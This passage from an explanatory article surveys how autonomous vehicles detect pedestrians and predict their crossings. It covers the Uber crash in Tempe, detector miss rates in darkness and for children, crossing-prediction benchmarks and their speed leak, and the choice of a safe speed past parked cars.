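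When the software finally detected the emergency, it withheld braking for one second. Engineers had added this pause because they were concerned about false alarms. It gave the software time to check the hazard or the human operator time to take over, but the system did not alert the operator when the pause began. By the time it ended, the car could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, and it was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her.

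The braking limits also meant that the car had to recognize a pedestrian early. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s², but could increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it took 1.4 seconds to reach full braking. By a rough calculation, the car needed about 2.1 seconds to stop short of her, so a correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been in time. Without the pause, braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph. Uber later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h). On Monfort and Mueller's injury curve, an average adult's risk of death is about a third at 39 mph, the actual impact speed, and about 2% at 23 mph. On the older American curve they use for comparison, the risk at 23 mph is nearer 10%.

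After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to treat mid-block crossing as a possible goal. It also removed the pause and allowed hard braking to reduce an impact. In Uber's simulation, the revised software identified the woman 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped the car in time. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where a mistaken hard stop is less dangerous.

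The Volvo's own AEB could have provided a simple, independent check on Uber's complicated system, but Uber switched it off during automated driving because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement and found that its AEB would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it probably overstates the AEB's performance.

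The operator looked down towards her phone for about five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as contributing factors.

### Darkness and rain

Most recent studies of when pedestrian detection weakens test camera software on single photographs. They usually count a person as missed if the box the software draws around them overlaps the true one by less than half. A driverless taxi receives many images of each person and also uses lidar and radar, so the rate at which it fails to notice people would differ from these miss rates. It depends most on repeated images and other sensors in the conditions where the miss rates are highest.

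Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors only on pictures taken on clear days, then tested them in other conditions. YOLO11m, the most accurate detector in clear daylight, missed 45% of people on clear days, 53% in snow, 55% in fog, 58% in rain and 64% at night. These detectors had no training on rain or darkness, whereas a company that operates at night can train on night images. The clear-day pictures also came from a different collection from the others, so differences in streets and cameras may explain part of the gap.

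Confidence scores can be unreliable too. In the same study, the DETR detector's scores differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 44 percentage points in clear daylight and 58 at night. Fusion software that relied on such scores could give the camera far too much or too little weight. The YOLO detectors' scores stayed within 3 points of their accuracy in all conditions, even though these detectors also missed many more people in the dark.

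### Children, posture and partly hidden people

The share of pedestrians that detectors miss differs as much between adults and children as between day and night. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li et al. (2023) ran eight older detectors on four collections of street images in which they had labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed the following shares of pedestrians.

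| | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 19% | 41% |
| Night | 38% | 63% |

The night figure for children is based on only about 70 children, so its exact size is uncertain. However, all eight detectors missed children more often than adults, both by day and at night, so the direction of the difference is clear. The difference remains even in better detectors. Faster R-CNN missed only 5% of adults overall but 26% of children. Li et al. suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image. An older estimate, which Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite, is that detectors miss children only 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults.

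Li et al. found no significant difference in the detectors' average miss rate by skin tone. The detectors missed men and women equally often by day, but at night they missed 37% of women and 33% of men.

Children are hard to detect partly because of the training data. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that standard image collections lack age labels and often include too few young people. Without age labels in their test images, developers cannot measure how many children their software misses.

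Parked cars also easily hide children, and detection depends partly on which part of the body remains visible. Khoshkdahan and colleagues analysed 194,909 pedestrians whose joints annotators had marked as visible or hidden. At a confidence threshold of 0.25, their eight detectors missed 22% of all pedestrians on average. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 5 for part of the face. A parked car hides the lower joints, which had the largest effect on detection. Hiding an ankle raised the miss rate by about 6 points for Cascade R-CNN but about 33 for the general-purpose YOLOv12 detectors, so much of the problem lies in the choice and training of the detector.

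Posture had smaller effects. The detectors' miss rate was 7 percentage points higher for people with their legs together than for people in mid-stride. For people in side view, it was 3 points higher than for those facing the camera and 6 points higher than for those with their backs to it. A person crossing in front of a car is usually in side view, and one about to step off the kerb may be standing with legs together. Both effects persisted when the researchers looked only at people who appeared large in the image, so distance does not explain them. The study's categories do not cover people who are crouching or have fallen, like the toddler in Noe Valley.

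### Wheelchairs and other mobility aids

There is less evidence on people who use wheelchairs, walkers or canes. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, point out that the main public collections of driving images, including those from Waymo and nuScenes, do not distinguish these people from other pedestrians. Without that distinction, a company could train its detector on images of thousands of wheelchair users and still be unable to calculate how many it misses.

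Liu and colleagues collected about 28,000 labelled images, but they filmed them from a 4 m pole in a Montreal car park, with graduate students acting as users of mobility aids. The images can be used to test whether software confuses a walker with a wheelchair, but not to measure how often a moving car would fail to detect either. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) found that every model it tested recognised powered wheelchairs less reliably than manual ones. However, its test set had only 47 images of powered chairs, and the models had to identify the type of chair, not detect a person in traffic.

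Software with a fixed list of labels can also assign high confidence to a wrong label when it encounters an unfamiliar mobility aid, according to the benchmark. The woman in Tempe was similarly hard to label because a person pushing a bicycle doesn't fit neatly under either "pedestrian" or "bicycle". Some newer detectors match images to written descriptions instead of a fixed list, and *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025) reports that one of them, Grounding DINO, identified wheelchair users. But for avoiding a collision, labelling an object exactly matters less than detecting that it is there and moving towards the road.

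### Reflective clothing and consumer emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) on ordinary cars uses far fewer sensors than a robotaxi does. Eight small SUVs that IIHS tested in darkness relied on one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. Tests of such cars measure the whole system from sensor to brake, which tests on photographs cannot do.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time track tests of three 2023 models. Each car approached at 25 mph (40 km/h) while an adult dummy crossed in front of it. The researchers varied the dummy's clothing and the crosswalk lighting. The table gives the average speed reduction for two of the cars with their headlights on low beam, where 100% means the car stopped in time.

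| Car and crosswalk lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips on limbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 10 lux | 9% | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39% | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30% | 38% | 53% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 10 lux | 31% | 33% | 58% | 0% |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84% | 32% | 62% | 0% |

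Neither car slowed for the reflective strips, which resembled the pattern on road workers' clothing. Strips on moving limbs help human drivers recognise a person quickly, but David Kidd, the study's author, thinks they probably confused the cars' sensors. The third car, a Subaru Forester, stopped in time in every run but one, in which it slowed by more than 80%. Consumer equipment can therefore handle reflective clothing, and the other two cars failed because of their particular designs. Three models are too few to show how common the fault is.

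These results also do not carry over to robotaxis. Lidar can measure a person's shape without street lighting, which gives the software another way to detect a pedestrian when the camera image is misleading. However, reflective strips can send so much of the laser pulse straight back that they overload the lidar's receiver and blur the person's outline. Operators would need to run the same clothing tests with their complete set of sensors to find out whether combining the sensor data resolves the problem.

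## Predicting whether a pedestrian will cross

Once the software is tracking a person near the road, it can estimate whether they will step out. A good estimate two or three seconds ahead lets the car slow gently and still have room to stop. But most people beside a road stay off it as any given car passes, so a car that acts on predicted crossings will often be wrong.

### The task and its test data

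In the usual research set-up, a model receives about half a second of dashcam video, with a box marking one pedestrian in every frame, and usually the car's speed. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for whether that person will cross. The prediction horizon is the time between the last frame and the possible crossing.

Most studies use one or both of two dashcam footage collections, JAAD and PIE, from the group of Iuliia Kotseruba, Amir Rasouli and John Tsotsos. The details below are from Vinkestijn and You and from *TrajFusionNet* (Landry and Akhloufi, 2025).

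| | JAAD (2016) | PIE (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Footage | 346 clips of 5 to 10 seconds | More than 6 hours |
| Places | Several in North America and Europe | Toronto |
| Weather | Varied | Clear |
| Pedestrians | 2,786, of whom 686 have behaviour labels | 1,842 |
| Car's speed | Categories such as "decelerating" | Measured |

JAAD and PIE both have limited coverage. Most of the labelled pedestrians in JAAD cross, and *PIP-Net* (2024), which presents another crossing model, notes that the PIE footage comes from a sunny, clear day. Huang and colleagues point out that PIE separates the intention to cross from the act of crossing. Someone waiting at the kerb for a gap in traffic intends to cross but may not move until the car has gone. Most models predict the act, because a car can only hit someone who enters the road.

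In 2021 Kotseruba, Rasouli and Tsotsos published a benchmark in which models are given 16 frames of video and predict whether a pedestrian will cross one to two seconds later. Fixing these settings made scores easier to compare, and most later researchers kept them. Of 40 papers that Vinkestijn and You counted, only 14 test predictions more than two seconds ahead and only 7 test as far as four seconds ahead, although a car may need four seconds to stop.

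The benchmark is also easier than real driving. Li, Zhong and Müller (2025), in *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments*, explain that the prediction horizon is measured back from an "event", which is the frame in which a crosser sets off or the last frame in which a non-crosser is visible. A car on the road gets no notice that an event is one or two seconds away. It has to make a new estimate for every person many times a second, and almost none of those moments come just before a crossing. Non-crossers also often leave the picture because the car is passing them, so the size and position of the bounding box may partly reveal whether a person will cross.

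Studies report several measures of a model's performance. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right, which can be misleadingly high when few pedestrians cross. About 27% of Vinkestijn and You's test samples from PIE are crossers, so a model that always predicted "not crossing" would be about 73% accurate. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of crossers the model correctly identifies, and specificity is the equivalent share for non-crossers. Precision is the share of predicted crossers who actually cross. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is high only if both are high.

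Unlike these measures, AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on the score at which the model raises an alarm. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pedestrian who crosses a higher score than a randomly chosen one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### How the models work

The simplest method extends a person's current path. Someone 2 m from the kerb who is walking towards it at 1.4 m/s will reach it in about 1.4 seconds. This works for people who keep walking, but a person standing at the kerb has no path to extend.

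Landry and Akhloufi's TrajFusionNet uses a learned version of this idea. One neural network predicts the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed for the next two seconds. A second network takes the observed and predicted values as input, while a parallel branch processes video images with the observed and predicted boxes drawn on them, so that it can relate the path to the kerb and the crossing. Removing the predicted path from the second network lowers accuracy on PIE from 92% to 89%. Working from images contributed to one of the model's mistakes, in which the car was turning and a person walking along the roadside therefore moved sideways across the image like someone crossing.

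Other models add information about the person and the scene. *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents ADAPT, which combines images with depth estimates, a map that labels the parts of the scene, and the positions of 17 points on the body. *ESIA* (Wu, Dang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that scores everyone in view jointly. It links pedestrians who are close together and face the same way, then searches for the most consistent set of predictions, since people in a group tend to cross together.

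Li and colleagues' model, MFT, takes short descriptions as input, such as whether the person is looking at the car or making a gesture, and whether the light is red. Human annotators supplied these descriptions. A car would have to produce them with software that makes mistakes, so MFT would probably do worse on the road than in the test.

Body posture seems to improve predictions less than one might expect. In *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) tested five models by shuffling one input at a time between test samples, so that it no longer matched the pedestrian. Shuffling the bounding boxes around pedestrians reduced accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points, compared with 5.1 for the car's speed, 4.7 for the image of the person's surroundings and 1.3 for body pose. The researchers note that software estimates pose poorly when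 people are distant or partly hidden, so the small drop for pose may be due more to poor measurement than to posture being uninformative.

Vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, can attempt the task without special training. Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025), in *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. It was right 54% of the time when the prompt only asked whether the marked person intended to cross. Telling it to examine posture and orientation raised this to 62%, and adding the change in the car's speed to the prompt raised it to 72%.

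The table compares recent models on PIE.

| Model | Horizon | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrajFusionNet (2025) | 1–2 s | 92% | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| TrajFusionNet+ (2026) | 1–2 s | 93% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| MFT (2025) | 1–2 s | 90% | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| ADAPT (2026) | 1–2 s | 92% | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4V with optimised prompts (2025) | About 0.5 s | 81% | 0.74 | 0.73 |

The first four models are too close to rank, because published results for a single model differ by more than these four do. PCPA, the model published with the 2021 benchmark, has an AUC on PIE of 0.91 in Landry and Akhloufi's comparison, 0.86 in the 2024 study by Azarmi and colleagues and 0.85 in Rahman and colleagues' paper. Small gains in accuracy can also require much more computing time. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, improved the accuracy of their earlier model by one percentage point, but increased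 the time per prediction from 12 to 197 milliseconds on the same consumer graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels nearly 3 m in 197 milliseconds.

Scores also fall when a model is trained on more than one data set. Landry and Akhloufi trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and JAAD together, leaving out the car's speed because JAAD doesn't include it. The AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.84 on PIE and from 0.86 to 0.78 on JAAD. An older model trained the same way predicted that everyone in JAAD would cross. Losing the speed explains part of the drop, but the researchers suspect that the models had also been overfitted to one set of streets.

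### Three and four seconds ahead

Vinkestijn and You (November 2026) made the most thorough attempt to predict crossings further ahead. They argue that predicting a crossing four seconds ahead is a different task from predicting it one second ahead, because the person is still planning the crossing, not yet carrying it out. Their counts from PIE, described earlier, support this, because four seconds before the event head direction separated crossers from non-crossers far better than movement towards the road did. Standing still was also informative, and was more common among non-crossers (64%) than crossers (34%), even though it can look like waiting to cross.

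Their system, GLANCE-LT, has two streams. The geometric stream is an existing model, TrEP or PVIM, that reads the boxes and the car's speed. The semantic stream is Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model with 32 billion parameters. It receives eight frames tiled into one picture, a sentence about the car's speed, and a prompt that lists seven cues to check:

- head and gaze
- waiting
- movement
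- the crossing place
- the traffic light
- other people crossing
- the car's own motion

The researchers fine-tuned this model on examples from two to four seconds before the event. They do not use its one-word answer directly, but calculate a score q from the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no". With p as the geometric stream's score, the combined score is

s = βp + (1 − β)q

where β sets the weight of the geometric stream and can differ between horizons. The table shows the results for the version with TrEP. The researchers trained all the models on PIE only, so JAAD tests whether they work on unfamiliar footage.

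| Model | PIE AUC, 3 s / 4 s | PIE F1, 3 s / 4 s | JAAD AUC, 3 s / 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrEP alone | 0.87 / 0.83 | 0.68 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.47 |
| PVIM alone | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| Semantic stream alone | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.57 / 0.63 |
| Semantic stream with TrEP | 0.89 / 0.84 | 0.73 / 0.66 | 0.57 / 0.56 |

On PIE, the combination performs best at both horizons. The gain in F1 at three seconds is substantial, but the gain in AUC at four seconds is only 0.01, which is too small to show a real improvement with 508 samples and a single training run of the semantic stream.

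On JAAD, the geometric models do no better than guessing at three and four seconds. The semantic stream alone reaches an AUC of 0.63 at four seconds, so it would rank a crosser above a non-crosser in 63 of 100 pairs. This is a weak basis for braking, because if both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, an alarm threshold low enough to catch 90% of crossers would also flag 79% of non-crossers. With the AUC of 0.84 from PIE, catching 90% of crossers would mean flagging 45% of non-crossers.

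Even the 0.63 is uncertain, because JAAD has only 59 samples at four seconds, about 20 of them crossers. By a standard estimate, the margin of error is roughly 0.15 either way, so the true value could be 0.5. The semantic stream scored above 0.5 at all four horizons, from one to four seconds, which makes luck a less likely explanation. But adding TrEP, which helped on PIE, lowered the result on JAAD to 0.56. There is not yet good evidence that any of these models can predict crossings four seconds ahead in a city outside its training data.

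### How the car's speed gives away the answer

Some of the success on PIE comes from the human driver of the camera car. If the driver sees a woman about to cross and lifts off the accelerator, the recording shows the car slowing a second or two before she crosses. A model trained on many such recordings learns that pedestrians cross when the car slows. It then does well on test footage because there, too, a human driver has already predicted the crossing and slowed down.

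Azarmi and colleagues found in 2024 that a model given only the car's speed reached an AUC of 0.83 on PIE. They conclude that such a model learns the driver's behaviour, not that of pedestrians. Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. MFT had an AUC of 0.71 when given only the pedestrian's position in the image, and adding the car's speed raised it to 0.91. That was slightly above the full model's AUC with gaze, gestures and traffic lights, although the full model was more accurate at its chosen threshold.

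The same problem affects GLANCE-LT. At four seconds, removing the car's speed from the prompt lowered the semantic stream's F1 to 0.38, while removing the head and gaze cue left it at 0.55, though the pictures still showed people's heads. A prompt with speed as its only cue scored 0.56, as good as all seven cues together. A prompt with only the head and gaze cue scored 0.50, compared with 0.31 for a prompt with no cues. Head direction is therefore informative, but the car's speed contributes more to the published scores.

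In a driverless car, no human has already predicted whether the pedestrian will cross. The planning software sets the speed, partly based on the crossing prediction. If the system has not recognised that someone is about to step out, the car keeps its speed. A model that has learned to associate steady speed with pedestrians who don't cross will then rate a crossing as less likely, which reinforces the error.

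Azarmi and colleagues tested whether five models could predict, half a second ahead, that pedestrians in dangerous situations would cross. The models' published accuracy on the full PIE dataset ranges from 81% to 92%.

| Situation | Crossers | Share caught, worst to best model |
|---|---|---|
| Car accelerating | 17 | 12% to 41% |
| Mid-block, within 15 m of the car | 6 | 17% to 50% |
| Green light for the car, which was turning | 28 | 21% to 46% |
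| Mid-block, no zebra crossing, car at constant speed | 8 | 25% to 38% |

The groups are small, but the models missed at least half of the crossers in each one. A vehicle most needs a warning for these crossings. Godbole, Gao and Tu (2025) similarly argue in *DRAMA-X* that the field concentrates on routine crossings and neglects jaywalking, sudden changes of direction and hesitation in the road. Their benchmark has 5,686 clips of mostly risky traffic scenes from Tokyo. However, its labels describe which way people are moving at that moment, so it does not test whether a model can anticipate a decision.

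Leaving out the car's speed removes the leak but also discards useful information, because people cross more readily in front of a slowing car. When Landry and Akhloufi removed speed from TrajFusionNet+, the share of PIE crossers it missed rose from 12% to 24%. Azarmi and colleagues suggest replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. But for a person standing still ahead of the car, that rate nearly equals the car's speed, so much of the leak would remain. A better safeguard would be to report results separately for crossings in which the car had not begun to slow.

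### From a probability to a speed

A predictor that does well on a benchmark can still raise mostly false alarms on the street. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pedestrians near the kerb will step out in front of the car. A predictor with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would correctly flag 90 of them, but would also flag 990 of the 9,900 pedestrians who stay on the kerb.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
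|---|---|---|---|
| Will step out | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Will not | 990 | 8,910 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,080 | 8,920 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,080 alarms, or about 8%, are right. On the bell-curve assumption, this predictor would have an AUC of about 0.97, which is better than any in the PIE comparison above. If 27% of the pedestrians were crossers, as in PIE, 77% of its alarms would be right. Precision measured on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how often a car would slow unnecessarily, or how often a signal triggered by the prediction would be shown to someone who is not going to cross.

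The effect of several alarms is easier to calculate with odds. The odds that a person will step out start at 1 to 99. An alarm is nine times as common among crossers (90%) as among non-crossers (10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 99, which is the same 8%. A second, independent alarm would raise the probability to 45%, and a third to 88%. On its own, a head turned to the road raises the probability only from 1% to about 2%, because it is about twice as common among crossers (73%) as among non-crossers (37%). As with detection, successive frames of the same person are far from independent, so in practice the probability should rise more slowly.

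A planner that brakes hard at a fixed threshold has the same trade-off as AEB between false alarms and late braking. At a predicted crossing probability of 8%, it would brake needlessly 11 times for every time it was right, but waiting until 88% may use up the extra reaction time that the prediction was meant to provide.

Slowing gradually avoids this choice because gentle and hard braking have different costs. Suppose an action has a benefit b if the person steps out and a cost c if not. With p as the probability of stepping out, the action is worth taking when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, that is, when

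p > c / (b + c)

Suppose easing off causes 1 unit of harm when it is unnecessary and prevents 50 when it is needed. It is then worthwhile if the probability that the pedestrian will cross is above about 2%. If hard braking causes 20 units of harm when unnecessary and prevents 60 when needed, it is worthwhile only above 25%. At 8%, the car should ease off and continue tracking the pedestrian.

Slowing down early can prevent a collision. At a gentle deceleration of 2 m/s², a car slows from 50 to 40 km/h in 1.4 seconds. If a person then steps out 15 m ahead and the latency is half a second, the car stops almost 2 m short on a dry road. If it were still travelling at 50 km/h, it would hit the person at 29 km/h. If nobody steps out and the car holds 40 km/h for two seconds before speeding up again, the trip takes less than a second longer. The predictor in the example would cause such a slowdown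 for about one in nine people near the kerb, so on a busy street the car would drive more slowly most of the time.

This method needs true probabilities, which these models' scores usually are not. Crossers are the minority in most training data, so researchers often give them extra weight. Rahman and colleagues weight crossers and non-crossers so that the two groups count equally, then treat any score of 0.5 or more as a crossing. In a well-fitted model trained this way, a score of 0.5 means the evidence favours neither outcome. For the kerbside pedestrians in the example, that score would leave the true probability at 1%, and a score of 0.9 would raise it to about 8%. A planner has to correct for how common crossings are on its current street, since the rate differs between a shopping street and a dual carriageway.

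### People who are undecided or hidden

A model can detect a plan to cross only after the person has formed one. Someone who sees a friend across the road and sets off half a second later had no plan to cross four seconds earlier, so even a larger model could not have detected one then. JAAD and PIE record when people set off but not when they decided to cross, so researchers cannot use them to calculate how many crossings are predictable in principle. Scores on PIE show that some crossings are predictable, at least among visible people on familiar streets.

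For other pedestrians, the decision depends on what the car does next. *Dynamics of Pedestrian Crossing Decisions Based on Vehicle Trajectories* (2019), which analyses both real traffic and simulations, found that people seem to take an increase in a car's time to arrival as a sign that it is safe to cross. They also update their estimates as the car changes speed. Landry and Akhloufi describe a case from PIE in which TrajFusionNet made a wrong prediction for this reason. The model predicted that a pedestrian standing near a zebra crossing would not cross. The car stopped to let other people over, and the pedestrian then quickly decided to cross too, away from the zebra crossing.

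When a pedestrian's decision depends on what the car does, the planner needs separate predictions for what the person will do if the car slows and if it keeps its speed, rather than a single probability of crossing. These are hard to learn separately because dashcam recordings show only what happened after the human driver's choice. Slowing as a precaution may also prompt someone to cross who would otherwise have waited. This is usually acceptable if the car can still stop, but a car that slows slightly and then speeds up could draw a person into the road and reach them sooner than they expected.

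These models have no data on a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so the only available estimate is how often people emerge in similar places. In Santa Monica, the school, the queue of cars and the other children nearby could all have raised that estimate before the girl came into view.

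## Choosing a speed before a hidden pedestrian appears

A car cannot react to someone its sensors have not picked up, but it can travel slowly enough to stop if that person appears. The stopping-distance formula gives the highest speed that allows this. Setting the stopping distance equal to the sight distance s gives vt + v²/2a = s, where t is the latency and a the deceleration. The positive solution of this quadratic equation is

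v = −at + √(a²t² + 2as)

The table uses a deceleration of 8 m/s² for a dry road and 5 m/s² for a wet one.

| Sight distance | Dry, 0.2 s latency | Wet, 0.2 s latency | Dry, 1 s latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 27 km/h | 22 km/h | 14 km/h |
| 10 m | 40 km/h | 33 km/h | 25 km/h |
| 15 m | 50 km/h | 41 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 20 m | 59 km/h | 47 km/h | 42 km/h |

The formula would bring traffic to a halt if applied literally. As a car draws level with a parked van, its distance to a person who might step out at the van's corner shrinks to zero, so the permitted speed does too. The car can keep moving because the person also needs time to reach its path.

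Suppose a person comes into view at a sideways distance g from the car's path and moves towards it at speed u. They reach it after g/u seconds, in which a car at a steady speed v covers vg/u metres. If the car is closer than that when they appear and keeps its speed, its front has passed before they arrive. If it is farther away, it has more room to stop. The hardest case is therefore a person who appears exactly vg/u metres ahead. Setting the stopping distance equal to vg/u and dividing by v gives

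v = 2a(g/u − t)

On a dry road with a latency of 0.2 seconds, the limits are as follows.

| Sideways gap | Person walks at 5 km/h | Person runs at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 30 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 1.5 m | 51 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 2 m | 71 km/h | 30 km/h |

An extra metre between the car and a row of parked vehicles raises the limit on the car's speed from 9 to 30 km/h when the hidden pedestrian is a running child. Where the lane is wide enough, moving over early is an easy alternative to slowing down and much safer than swerving after the child appears.

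Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, developed a more detailed speed limit of this kind for a car passing parked vehicles. It depends on the car's braking and reaction time, the pedestrian's speed and body width, and how well the sensors recognise that something could be hidden. Like the formula above, it covers only people hit by the front of the car, not those who run into its side. They found that even without worst-case assumptions, the car would have to drive far more slowly than traffic does today.

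### Planning for the worst case

A worst-case planner assumes that someone is hidden in every space large enough to hide a person. *Occlusion-aware Risk Assessment and Driving Strategy for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) calls these imagined people "phantom pedestrians". The planner calculates each phantom's reachable set, which contains every position the phantom could reach within a given time. If a child at the corner of a van can run at 10 km/h, the set extends 1.4 m from the corner after half a second and 2.8 m after one second. The planner rejects any path on which the car could not stop before entering the set.

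*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explicitly puts safety before comfort and traffic flow. Its planner had no collisions in three scenarios at intersections with blocked views, while moving through traffic at a reasonable pace. But the safety proof covers only hidden road users who stay within the assumed limits, so if the engineers assume that a hidden pedestrian walks at 5 km/h, the proof does not apply to a child who runs.

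A planner can reduce unnecessary caution by keeping a record of what the sensors saw a moment ago. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* (2023) divides the surroundings into grid cells and keeps a list of those that could contain a hidden road user. At each step, the list includes only cells that the car cannot see now and that someone could have reached from a cell on the previous list. Suppose the sensors saw an empty gap between two vans half a second before one van blocked the view. A runner could have got at most 1.4 m into that gap, so the planner does not need to allow for a child at its far end.

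When the car slows down also matters. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) compares three versions of a planner in a simulated approach to the crest of a hill, where a stationary vehicle may be hidden on the other side. The first version checks only for obstacles it can see. The second adds a safety filter, which intervenes when the planned path would leave no way to avoid a possible hidden object. The third slows down in advance, so the filter doesn't need to intervene and the car can stop when the vehicle comes into view. Slowing early is gentler on passengers and gives drivers behind more time to react. A hidden pedestrian is a harder case than a stationary vehicle because the pedestrian can move into the car's path after the car has planned its approach.

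*OcclusionCBF* (2026) tested a safety filter on wheeled robots in a scenario based on an accident in which a bus hid an approaching vehicle from a pedestrian. A robot with a conventional filter detected the hidden obstacle too late and collided with it. With the new filter, the robot steered away from the hidden area before detecting anything and reached its goal. The filter takes only a few milliseconds to run, so computing time does not prevent the use of such methods. The trial gives little evidence of how often a car on a street full of parked vehicles would have to slow down.

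### Planning with probabilities

A probabilistic planner estimates how likely it is that someone will emerge, then weighs the harm of a collision against the drawbacks of slowing down. Many researchers use a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a mathematical model for making decisions with incomplete information. The planner assigns a probability to each possible hidden situation and chooses the action with the best expected result. It can also take into account the benefit of a better view, for example by moving the car sideways in its lane to see past a van. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) notes that POMDP planners can drive less cautiously than worst-case planners but provide no safety guarantee, and need a simplified model of the world to keep the computation manageable.

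The right speed depends heavily on location, as an example with invented probabilities shows. Driving past 100 m of parked cars takes 9 seconds at 40 km/h and 14.4 seconds at 25 km/h, so slowing down adds 5.4 seconds. If slowing down prevents one collision in every 100 million passes on an ordinary street, the total delay per collision prevented is 150,000 hours, or about 17 years. If it prevents one in every 100,000 passes outside a school at drop-off time, the delay is 150 hours. People can hardly dispute that the delay is worthwhile outside the school, though they can reasonably disagree about the ordinary street.

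This method is weak because engineers have to estimate how often very rare events happen. A fleet could pass a street corner a million times without seeing a child run out, and the true rate could still be one in a million. Averages also hide large differences in risk, since a street outside a school is far more dangerous at 8:30 in the morning than at midnight. An operator should therefore base the estimate on the time and the people nearby as well as on past crashes there.

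A planner could combine the two methods, using probabilities to choose its normal speed and a worst-case calculation to limit how bad a collision could be. With a 1 m gap and a child running at 10 km/h, a car must approach at no more than 9 km/h to be sure of stopping. If the designers accept an impact at up to 15 km/h, the car can approach at 20 km/h. This compromise still allows some injuries, but it rules out the worst ones and delays the car much less than guaranteeing a stop would.

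### Which behaviour a car has to allow for

Like human drivers, these planners must assume some limit on what a hidden person might do. Graubohm and colleagues explain that, under the principle of trust in German law, a driver need not expect an adult on the pavement to run into the road without warning. The principle does not cover children or people who show clear signs of impaired judgement, yet even careful drivers seldom crawl past every parked car that could hide a child. A developer has to choose a speed for a whole fleet, not just defend a single decision as a driver would after hitting someone.

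Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye, is meant to define what a car must do to avoid being responsible for a crash. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) sets minimum distances between vehicles and specifies how each must respond when the distance becomes unsafe. It proves that cars will not collide if all of them follow the rules. When another road user breaks the rules, a car must still avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another one. But RSS does not require a car to avoid every accident if that would mean always driving extremely slowly.

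Later RSS documentation sets two conditions under which the car is not responsible for a collision with a pedestrian who comes out from behind an obstacle. The car must stop accelerating as soon as the person becomes visible, and its average speed between that moment and the collision must be lower than the pedestrian's. Since both speeds are averaged over the same period, the car must travel a shorter distance than the pedestrian does. If a person appears 1 m from the car's path and walks into it, the car has less than 1 m in which to stop. By the first formula, it must have been travelling at less than 10 km/h.

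Graubohm and colleagues reach the same figure and see a contradiction, because the RSS publications also describe slowing for every possible hidden person as too defensive. They add that RSS is mainly a way to exclude responsibility. A car could meet the RSS conditions and still pose a risk the public would not accept.

IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, sets out which kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour a safety model should take into account, such as how fast a pedestrian might move, but leaves the numerical values to developers. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but two companies can follow the standard and still permit very different speeds past the same row of cars. If one assumes that a hidden child moves at 5 km/h and the other assumes 10 km/h, their permitted speeds can be 30 km/h and 9 km/h respectively. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not settle such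 choices alone and call for a broad public debate.

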